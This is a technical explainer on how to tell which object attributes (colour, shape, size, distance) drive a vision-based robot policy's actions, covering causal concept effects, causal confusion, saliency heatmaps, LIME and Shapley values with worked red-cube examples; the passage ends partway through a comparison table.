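# Explaining which object attributes drive a vision-based robot policy's actions

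## What it means for an attribute to drive a robot's action

A vision-based robot policy is a learned function that maps camera images to robot actions. Many policies also take in the robot's own state, such as its joint angles or gripper opening, and an instruction in words. Engineers create the function by fitting a neural network to data, so it contains no readable rule such as "approach the object if it is red". Explaining a policy by attributes means finding out which properties of an object (its colour, brightness, size, shape or distance) make the policy act as it does. This matters because a policy can pick up the right object for a reason that fails elsewhere. If it reaches for a box because the box is dark, it may well also reach for a dark shoe and ignore a white box.

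### How policies learn to act from images

Engineers train visual policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded images. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the transfer of skills from an expert to a learner, and warns that demonstrations often contain much information irrelevant to the task. In reinforcement learning, the system learns without demonstrations, by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as a policy that maximises the cumulative reward. Both methods score only the actions, so a network that makes the right movement because of an object's colour scores the same as one that makes it because of its shape.

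The large current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are networks first trained on images and text and then trained further to output actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the design to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out a given task, and returned a string of numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening. The robot moved a few inches, and the cycle repeated with a new image. To collect the training data, workers steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model as of November 2026.

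### A region of the image and a property of the object

Someone who wants to know why the gripper moved left can ask where in the image the cause lies, or which property of the thing at that place was the cause. Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, illustrate the gap with a car: a method that highlights it does not tell anyone whether the car's model or its colour mattered. (In their own experiments a network trained on an orange box turned out to respond to darkness.)

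Sharper highlighting does not show which attribute drives the action, because attributes share pixels. The edges of a red cube show its shape, but they are also where its red meets the colour of the table. Distance is even harder to isolate because it has no pixels of its own and appears only through cues such as apparent size and height in the frame.

### The effect of changing one attribute

What would settle the matter is a change in the attribute and in nothing else. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into a definition for image classifiers. Let C be a concept that is present (1) or absent (0), I the image, and f(I) the classifier's output. The causal concept effect is

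$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

E stands for an average over images, and do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to 1, rather than selecting images where it is already 1. The difference matters when attributes tend to occur together. If most of the red things in a kitchen are mugs, comparing the robot's behaviour on red things and other things largely means comparing mugs with everything else. Painting one mug blue, while keeping its position and lighting the same, separates the effect of colour from that of being a mug. To apply the definition to a policy, one replaces the classifier's output with a quantity taken from the action, such as leftward speed, in which case the effect is measured in centimetres per second.

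Goyal and colleagues point out that this assumes one can change a single concept and leave all the others alone, which may fail when concepts exclude each other. A similar problem arises in robot scenes, where moving an object farther away also shrinks it in the image. To test the effect of distance at a constant image size, an experimenter has to use a larger object, which changes the real size too.

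The formula also gives an average effect, which can hide differences between scenes. For example, a policy might ignore colour in nearly every scene but depend on it in one. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for language models, distinguishes the average effect from the individual effect, which is the effect of changing only the concept in one particular input. An engineer investigating an accident needs the individual effect for the scene where it happened.

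### Choosing what to explain

Unlike a classifier, which has a class score, a robot policy has no single obvious number to explain. Its actions are usually continuous and have several dimensions. The VLA model in *Rho* (2026), for example, represents them as vectors of up to 32 numbers. Modern VLA models also output actions in chunks, which *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) defines as sequences of future actions from a single pass through the network. Chunking avoids a slow pass at every control step and makes the motion smoother. The policy tested in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) produces 100 steps at a time at 50 steps per second, so one chunk covers two seconds of movement. One of the networks that Sagar and colleagues examined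 outputs 360 numbers for 36 timesteps.

There is no single answer to which attribute caused these 360 numbers, so somebody has to pick one quantity to ask about, called the action target. Sagar and colleagues define the target with rules over the output, for instance that the arm moves right and down while the gripper is open. A target can also span more than a moment. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they concern a single action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy.

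Which attributes matter can depend on which part of the robot's behaviour is measured. Colour may affect how the gripper approaches an object, while size determines how far it closes. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) added look-alike objects to a scene in *What Matters, When?* and found that picking and placing were sensitive to different attributes. Users care about success over a complete run, but a failed run does not by itself show which movement an attribute altered. Each action also changes the next image, so a small early effect can grow or disappear before the run ends.

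### When the training data leave the answer open

Suppose an engineer trains a robot to approach objects, using demonstrations in which every target is a red cube. Let r = 1 if an object is red and 0 otherwise, and let c = 1 if it is a cube and 0 otherwise. The action target v is the robot's speed toward the object, which is always 10 cm/s in the demonstrations. Three invented policies fit these demonstrations perfectly. Policy A depends on colour, B on shape, and C on the two together.

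| Object | r | c | Policy A: v = 10r | Policy B: v = 10c | Policy C: v = 10rc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Red ball | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policies behave identically on red cubes, so more demonstrations with red cubes could not distinguish them, however many were added. They differ in the rows for objects that were not in the training data. Changing a red cube to blue lowers the speed by 10 cm/s under A and C but does not change it under B. Under C, the effect of colour also depends on shape, because the speed for a ball is zero whatever its colour.

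Real training sets come close to this. In *ReShoot* (2026), all 100 recorded demonstrations for one robot used black objects. The researchers trained one policy on the recordings alone and another on the recordings plus synthetic copies with the objects recoloured. The two policies performed equally well on black objects. Only recoloured objects could show a difference in how the policies handled colour, and on those objects the policy trained with the synthetic copies succeeded in 47.5% of trials.

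Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent from pixels to find a yellow diagonal line in a video-game maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, even though the reward was correct throughout training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and found that such networks do not consistently favour colour over shape. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents took the line and others took the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, and the network receives red and green as separate channels, so it can detect a yellow line through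 either one. An agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line moderately well (R² = 0.56). Part of the apparent preference for shape therefore came from the channel the agent happened to rely on. An explanation of one trained policy may thus be false of the same policy after retraining, and the property that matters to a network may not be on any human's list of attributes.

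A robot can also obey "take the red one" throughout training without using the object's colour, by responding to the word alone. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested VLA models on layouts that recombined familiar colours and positions. One of them, GR00T-N1.6, followed instructions about position 100% of the time and instructions about colour 5% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was consistently applying a wrong rule. The word "red" triggered a learned movement, such as moving down, whatever the scene contained. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces visual shortcuts in VLA models, such as reliance on viewpoint or background, to the limited diversity of robot demonstrations.

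### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named the general form of this problem in imitation learning "causal confusion". It gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. The camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since the light predicts braking almost perfectly, the network learns to brake when the light is on. Its error on the recorded data is low, but it fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking and no human is there to press the pedal first. An identical network with the dashboard masked out drives well.

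They then produced the effect in experiments. In the Atari game Pong, they printed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen. The policy that had the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played the game. Driving results that they cite from earlier work show the same pattern. A policy given a history of the car's positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but covered little more than half the distance and collided about twice as often (with a wide spread between runs). Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also describe low error on the recordings and poor performance on deployment in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. Accuracy on held-out demonstrations is therefore no evidence that a policy uses the right property.

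Chen and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one arm to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed places nearby. The robot completed 89% of transfers with the extra cubes present and 23% with them removed. Without them, it still touched the target cube in 87% of runs, so most failures came later, in lifting and handing over. Chen and colleagues call this causal confusion. The results show that the surroundings affected the robot's actions, but not whether the policy relied on the extra cubes' colour, relied on their positions, or simply broke down on an unfamiliar image.

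That last possibility is close to a rival diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), which treats the whole family of failures as a persistent risk of imitation learning, notes earlier work that blamed feedback-driven covariate shift rather than causal confusion. In this kind of shift, the policy's own actions carry it into situations that the demonstrations did not cover. The choice of diagnosis matters little for attribute explanations, because under either one, a good fit to the recordings does not show which property the policy uses.

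The brake light is a consequence of the driver's own action, so a policy that relies on it starts to go wrong as soon as it takes over. Redness simply always appears with the cube, so a policy that relies on it can work for years until somebody brings in a blue one. What caused the demonstrator to act may also differ from what causes the trained policy to act. De Haan and colleagues want to build policies for which the two are the same. An explanation of a finished policy concerns only what causes the policy to act, whether or not that cause is sensible.

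### Visible, encoded and used

Suppose a method reports that colour "matters" to policy B, which responds to shape alone. This could mean that colour is *visible* in the region the method marks, which is true for B because the region contains the red cube. It could also mean that colour is *encoded* in the network, so that someone with access to its internal activations can read off whether the object is red. This may be true of B as well, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. Or it could mean that colour is *used*, so that changing the colour alone changes the action, but this is false for B.

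An explanation method can give an attribute a high score even when the attribute has no causal effect on the model's output. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. When they flipped the colour of the test bars, the classifier's answers stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that scores a concept using a direction in the network's internal activations, still gave colour 1.0, the highest possible score. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation in the data probably caused the high score. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) classes the TCAV score as associative and the causal concept effect as causal.

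Chavan and colleagues describe their attention maps and analyses of internal representations as correlational, so they added an intervention. One of their policies receives a small picture of the object it should pick. When they swapped in a picture of a distractor, the rate at which the robot chose the distractor rose from 0–1% to 35–91%. This shows that the policy uses the picture, but it doesn't show which attribute in the picture drives the choice, because the swap replaced the object's whole appearance at once.

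## Heatmaps that mark the pixels a policy responds to

A heatmap shows how strongly each pixel or region of the camera image affects the action target. Making one doesn't require a list of attributes or retraining the policy. Some methods calculate the effect from the network's derivatives or weights, while others hide part of the image and measure how the action changes.

### Gradients

The simplest heatmap is a gradient. Let S be the number to explain and xᵢ the value of pixel i. The map shows ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which S changes as that pixel becomes slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

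In a deep network the gradient describes only tiny changes. It can be close to zero on a pixel that matters a great deal, if the network's response to that pixel has levelled off. One remedy is to multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Another, called integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image b, which stands for the absence of content, to the real image x. With t as the position on the path, from 0 to 1, pixel i scores

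$$(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\,b+t(x-b)}\,dt.$$

Both remedies can give misleading results for questions about brightness. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is zero at every black pixel, so a black object scores zero even if the policy approaches it because it is black. Multiplying by the pixel's value has the same effect if black is encoded as 0.

For a robot policy, the gradient has to start from a target, a number computed from the policy's actions. *STAR* (2026) averages the actions in a chunk and uses the length of that average along its own direction, which is held fixed. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) studies a policy that refines random noise into a movement over 32 steps, and it sums the squares of the action outputs across all the steps. Both targets respond only to changes along the direction of the current output, so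 a pixel that would turn the arm sideways at the same speed gets almost no weight. The gradient of leftward speed would better explain why the gripper moved left.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer of a network. That layer contains a set of grids Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of a class score yᶜ over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

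$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) applied this to a robot policy in *Beyond performance* by replacing the class score with the sum of the network's outputs. They wanted to know why Octo, a public policy trained on recordings of real robots, had failed every task in their simulator. The tasks were simple, such as touching an object that the instruction named by colour or shape. About 50 attempts to train a new action component on top of Octo also failed. The same component learned a simple version of the task within 80,000 steps when it received the true offset to the object instead of Octo's output, which suggested that Octo was the problem.

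The heatmaps suggested a different cause in each of Octo's two sizes. In the larger model, the image layers failed to pick out the objects in simulated scenes. In the smaller model, they picked out the objects and the gripper well, but the heatmap stayed the same whichever object the instruction named. On real photographs, however, the instruction "Grab the purple eggplant" moved the larger model's highlight to the eggplant. The map doesn't show whether the model found the eggplant by its colour or shape.

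Kube and colleagues took their gradients from the values that Octo passes to its action component and left out the component. Their maps therefore show what influences Octo's summary of the scene but do not explain any particular movement. They also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which makes negligible effects look as vivid as large ones.

### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts from the output and passes its value back through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. One common rule counts only the positive weights, w⁺ = max(w, 0):

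$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}^{+}}\,R_j.$$

The relevance that arrives at the pixels forms the heatmap.

Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, adapted the rule to policies that output motor torques. A negative torque only turns a joint the other way, but negative relevance would cancel positive relevance in the sum. They therefore take the absolute value of a negative torque and distribute it over the negative weights. To merge the joints' maps into one, they give joint j a weight αⱼ proportional to Δpⱼ/τⱼ, where Δpⱼ is the distance the end effector (the arm's hand or tool) moves when the torque τⱼ acts alone. A joint that barely moves the end effector thus contributes little to the heatmap.

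Kim and Choi examined simulated arms that reached for a target, inserted a peg and opened a door, and a real Baxter robot that brought a block in one hand to its other hand. Many bright spots in the heatmaps lay on things irrelevant to the task, such as the top of a desk. In the door task, these spots scored higher than the useful ones. The policies still completed the tasks, and Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can succeed without relying on task-relevant image features.

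The conclusion depends on the heatmaps being accurate, since Kim and Choi did not cover the useless spots to see whether the arm moved differently. The policies also received joint positions and velocities. The image accounted for about 20% of the relevance in simulated reaching, 60% in peg insertion, 30% in door opening and 35% on the Baxter. Its share was highest at the start of a run, then fell, but rose again when the experimenters moved the target midway. This fits a policy that uses the image to choose a path and then follows it mainly using joint positions. A heatmap from late in a run may therefore reveal little about how the robot chose its object.

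### Blurring a patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed. Let I be the image, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft mask centred on position (i, j). The altered image and the score for that position are

$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M,\qquad S(i,j)=\tfrac12\lVert\pi(I)-\pi(I')\rVert^2,$$

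where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and π stands for the scores the agent gives its possible moves. For a robot, one puts the action vector or the chosen action target in place of π. They preferred blur to a grey square because a square adds edges and a colour of its own, to which the network may react.

One of their agents beat its opponent in Pong more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. They also deliberately gave agents a wrong basis for acting by encoding an expert's next move in "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. The maps helped non-experts detect agents that were right for the wrong reason. A heatmap can single out hint pixels because they occupy their own part of the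 image, whereas an object's colour has no separate location.

### Random masks and the Interventional Significance Score

Hiding one patch at a time takes many runs of the network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, hide many patches at once, at random, and work out afterwards which ones mattered. LIME would fit a simple model to such trials, but their Interventional Significance Score only averages them:

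1. Run the policy on the unaltered images and record the action a*.
2. Draw a random mask on a 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability p, and enlarge it to the size of the image.
3. Replace the hidden cells with a blurred copy, run the policy again and record the squared change in the action, δₖ = ‖aₖ − a*‖².
4. Credit δₖ to every hidden pixel.
5. Repeat for N masks and divide each pixel's total by N(1 − p), the number of times one expects it to be hidden.

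With mₖᵢ = 1 if mask k keeps pixel i and 0 if it hides it, the score is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta_k\,(1-m_{ki}).$$

They settled on N = 100 and p = 0.3. Their settings table lists p as the "mask ratio", but in the algorithm p is the probability of keeping a cell.

Suppose a cube fills one cell of the grid, and the robot's speed falls from 10 to 0 cm/s whenever a mask hides the cube. Each of these masks has δ = 100, so the cube's cell scores 100. An empty patch of table scores about 70, because 70% of the masks that hide the patch also hide the cube. The scores are therefore useful for ranking regions, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, but a region can score high without having any influence.

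To turn the ranking into a verdict on a policy, they divide the image into the robot, the objects and supports that the task needs, and "nuisance", which covers the background, reflections and irrelevant objects. If Hₖ is the set of regions that make up the top k% of the score, and Ω the nuisance area, the Nuisance Mass Ratio is

$$\mathrm{NMR@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|H_k\cap\Omega|}{|H_k|}\right].$$

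Zhang and colleagues computed this ratio for π0.5, a VLA model, on 41 simulated tasks, running each task 25 times with each of five random seeds. The ratio correlated with success at r = −0.77, so the model tended to fail on tasks where nuisance regions ranked high. That correlation is for k = 10, which they chose as the best of five cut-offs using the same data. The model had trained on 18 of the tasks, where it succeeded 59% of the time, and the other 23 were new to it, where it succeeded 24% of the time. Unfamiliarity could raise the ratio and lower success separately, so the correlation does not show that reliance on the background caused the failures. A low ratio also does not rule out reliance on the wrong attribute, because a policy that picks up a box only because it is dark could still score 0, the best possible value.

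In another test they altered only the nuisance regions, by changing the texture, warping the shapes or covering patches. They checked whether the heatmap changed most in the episodes where the action changed most. The correlations for their score were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 across the three kinds of alteration, against 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention maps. The comparison favours their score, since they calculate it from changes in the action and took the attention from the image encoder alone, before the network combines the image with the instruction.

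One map takes 5.18 seconds, against 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy, so the method is limited to analysis after the fact. Zhang and colleagues list two further limitations. Outside a simulator, the ratio depends on software that correctly outlines the nuisance regions. The squared change in the action is also a good measure only if the policy has one main course of action at a time. If it could pass an obstacle on either side, a mask may switch it from one good path to the other and produce a huge δ. The navigation study *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) adapts the score to models that output discrete moves by comparing the end points of the original and altered sequences.

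### Attention maps

Most VLA models are transformers, which split the image into patches and compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the network's input draws on every other part. Averaging the weights between the actions and the image patches gives a heatmap with almost no extra computation. But a large weight does not show that information from that patch changes the action. Agrawal and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight A by its gradient G and keep only the positive part, ReLU(G ⊙ A), before combining the results across the network.

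They tested the maps by hiding the highest-ranked patches each time the robot planned its next movement and letting it act on the remaining patches. The better the map, the more this should lower the robot's success rate. The table gives success rates on two simulated benchmarks with 10% of the patches hidden.

| How the hidden patches were chosen | Meta-World | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.8% | 84.5% |
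| Raw attention, early layers | 35.4% | 41.5% |
| Raw attention, all layers | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 18.8% | 59.5% |

The patches marked by all three methods mattered more than random ones, but the best method on Meta-World was the worst on LIBERO. Agrawal and colleagues had tuned their own method on both benchmarks but not the raw-attention method. The ranking also depends on the measure. When they compared single predictions on Meta-World, without letting the robot act on the altered images, hiding the patches chosen by raw attention changed the action slightly more than hiding those chosen by their own method.

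Their maps also highlighted corners of the image that were irrelevant to the task. The researchers attributed this to a known property of vision transformers, which store information about the whole image in patches that have little content of their own. If so, what is visible in a bright patch may not matter to the policy, and a heatmap can be wrong even about location.

### Masking whole objects

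One can also hide whole objects instead of patches. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes a version for video games that finds each object by matching it to a template, paints over it in the background colour and measures the change in the values the agent assigns to its moves. *VLA-Trace* (2026) similarly masks the target objects, the gripper, the robot's body and the background separately to check whether the regions that attention maps highlight are needed for the action.

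Any mask damages the image, so a drop in performance needs a comparison with masks of the same size elsewhere. *See like a Robot* (2026) made this comparison for a policy that receives pointmaps, which give the spatial coordinates of the surface seen at each pixel. Hiding the target and the robot in the pointmaps lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. The robot still succeeded 51.5% of the time with equally large masks in irrelevant places, and 52.5% with the same number of scattered pixels hidden. Pointmaps carry no colour, so the test shows that the policy used the geometry of the target and the robot, though not whether position, size or shape mattered most.

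### The same heatmap for three different policies

With an ordinary camera image, hiding an object removes all its attributes at once. The three invented policies in the red-cube example approach a red cube at 10 cm/s, A because it is red, B because it is a cube and C because it is both. Hiding the cube sets both r and c to 0, so the speed falls to 0 under all three rules (10r, 10c and 10rc). The formula of Greydanus and colleagues gives the cube a score of ½(10 − 0)² = 50 in each case and the empty table a score of 0. The three heatmaps are identical, although A would approach a red ball and B would not.

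A mask that preserves part of the object's appearance could distinguish the policies, but the result would be easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues note that their blur removes fine detail and preserves local colour. A blurred red cube becomes a red smudge, which policy A might still approach at full speed while policy B stopped. The heatmap for A would then be blank on the cube, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that A ignores the cube, when it responds to the colour that the blur preserved.

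### Randomising the network's weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the maps before and after. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, produced almost the same map from a randomised network as from a trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values was gone.

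They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. The gradient maps again changed a good deal, while guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of the image.

Kube and colleagues ran the weight test on Octo. After they randomised the model's weights, most of the maps were blank and the rest looked like noise, so their method passed. Kim and Choi had checked three methods against each other. One of them was guided backpropagation, which failed the weight test, so the agreement among the three is less reassuring.

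Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps made of random noise score very well on it, because the test rewards any map that changes. They also found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation were much better than plain gradients at finding the regions that lowered a classifier's score when blurred. Part of the explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, an accurate map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation.

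The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test that used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted a shape for a network trained to name the shape, and a digit for a network trained to name the digit. They could separate shape from digit because the two belonged to different objects in different places.

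### Changing the scene to check an interpretation

Even an accurate heatmap can be misinterpreted. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that cited heatmaps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three such interpretations by changing the state of the game and having the game draw the new screen. They point out that blurring or masking pixels can produce images that the game never would.

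In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, heatmaps had highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent aims at such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlight did not reliably follow the gap. The original map may have been correct about that one frame, but one highlight is not enough evidence for a general rule about tunnels.

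In another case, measurements did not support a pattern that the researchers had seen by eye. In the maze game Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the heatmap, as though the agent watched for nearby danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had no detectable effect on brightness.

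The maps for Amidar also highlighted the displayed score, which a player doesn't need to look at. Altering the score made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, so the agent did use it. But the score's brightness on the heatmap stayed much the same under all the alterations and correlated only weakly with the drop in performance (0.04 to 0.27). Atrey and colleagues concluded that heatmaps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

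### What a heatmap can settle

If masking the wall behind the table changes the robot's movement, and equal masks elsewhere do not, then the movement depends on that part of the image. An engineer can identify this as a fault without knowing whether the wall's colour or texture is responsible. The result still depends on what replaces the masked pixels, so *VLA-Trace* interprets each drop in performance in light of the region masked and the kind of replacement.

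Finding that masking a region has no effect is weaker evidence, because the policy may get the same information elsewhere, such as from a second camera. Agrawal and colleagues suspect this is why the choice of map mattered less on LIBERO, which has two views. One should hide an object in all the views at once before concluding that the policy ignores it.

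## Simple models fitted around one decision

A local surrogate scores whatever an engineer can switch on and off, whereas a heatmap scores places in the image. The things switched can be regions, whole cameras or, in principle, attributes. The engineer makes many altered versions of one input, runs the policy on each, and fits a simple model that predicts the action target from which things were on or off. The model's coefficients are the explanation, and they apply only to the policy's decision on that input.

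### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain classifiers. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a robot policy:

1. Choose an action target f, such as leftward speed, and a camera image x.
2. Cut the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
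3. Draw a random list z′ of ones and zeros, one for each superpixel, and paint over every superpixel that has a zero.
4. Run the policy on the altered image z and record f(z).
5. Repeat, typically about 1,000 times, and give more weight to altered images that are closer to the original.
6. Fit a linear model g that predicts f(z) from z′ using at most K superpixels.

In symbols, the explanation is the model that minimises

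$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity and is infinite here for any model with more than K coefficients. An exact search would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares.

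Suppose a robot approaches a cube at 10 cm/s and stops when a mask hides the cube. The model g = 10 × (cube visible) fits every sample exactly, so the cube gets a weight of 10 and the table gets 0. The Interventional Significance Score wrongly credits empty table, but regression avoids this error by comparing masks that hide only the table with masks that also hide the cube. Regression needs more runs of the policy. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for π0.5, a thousand samples would take nearly a minute.

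The linear model may also fit badly. If the segmentation splits the cube into three faces, and the policy approaches as long as it can see one of them, hiding a single face doesn't change the action. Each face may then get a low weight even though the cube is essential. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing the result to the user. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which applies LIME to networks that judge whether images look authentic, computes this fit for each image and uses it to interpret the map.

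### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the explanation method SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The features take the place of the players. Start from a baseline input, switch the features to their real values one at a time, and note how much each switch changes the output. The change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all orders:

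$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the action target when the features in S have their real values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

The values add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the credit does this while also giving nothing to missing features and never lowering a feature's credit when its contribution grows. They also showed that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with

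$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where M is the number of features and |z′| the number switched on. LIME's usual weights are a matter of judgement and don't give this result. An exact calculation needs 2ᴹ settings of the switches, more than a million for 20 features, so in practice people sample.

The choice of baseline determines what the values explain. With a single reference object, they explain why the speed differs from the speed for that object. Lundberg and Lee instead average the output over the possible values of the missing features, given the known ones. This can credit an attribute that the policy ignores. Suppose half the objects in the data are red cubes and half are blue balls, and the invented policy B approaches cubes at 10 cm/s and balls at 0 cm/s, ignoring colour. Knowing that an object is red raises B's expected speed from 5 to 10 cm/s, because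 every red object in the data is a cube. For a red cube, colour and shape then get 2.5 cm/s each.

Lundberg and Lee also offer an approximation that treats the features as independent, and here it works better than the definition. It fills in shape without regard to colour and gives colour 0 and shape 5, which matches what B uses. But computing it requires running the policy on red balls and blue cubes, which the data do not contain.

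### What the switches stand for

A surrogate can only give weights to the things its switches control. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this in their original paper, using the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned images "retro". No set of superpixels can explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole image. An object's colour poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since a superpixel switch, like any mask, hides the colour along with everything else in the patch.

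The table shows this for the red-cube example. Policies A, B and C are the same as before, and D and E are also invented. The second column gives the weight of a superpixel switch that replaces the cube with bare tabletop. The third and fourth columns give Shapley values for switches that change only colour or only shape, with a blue ball as the baseline.

| Policy | Cube's superpixel | Colour | Shape | Speed toward a red ball |
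|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 if red | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B: 10 if a cube | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C: 10 if red and a cube | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D: 5 for red plus 5 for a cube | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E: 10 if red or a cube | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

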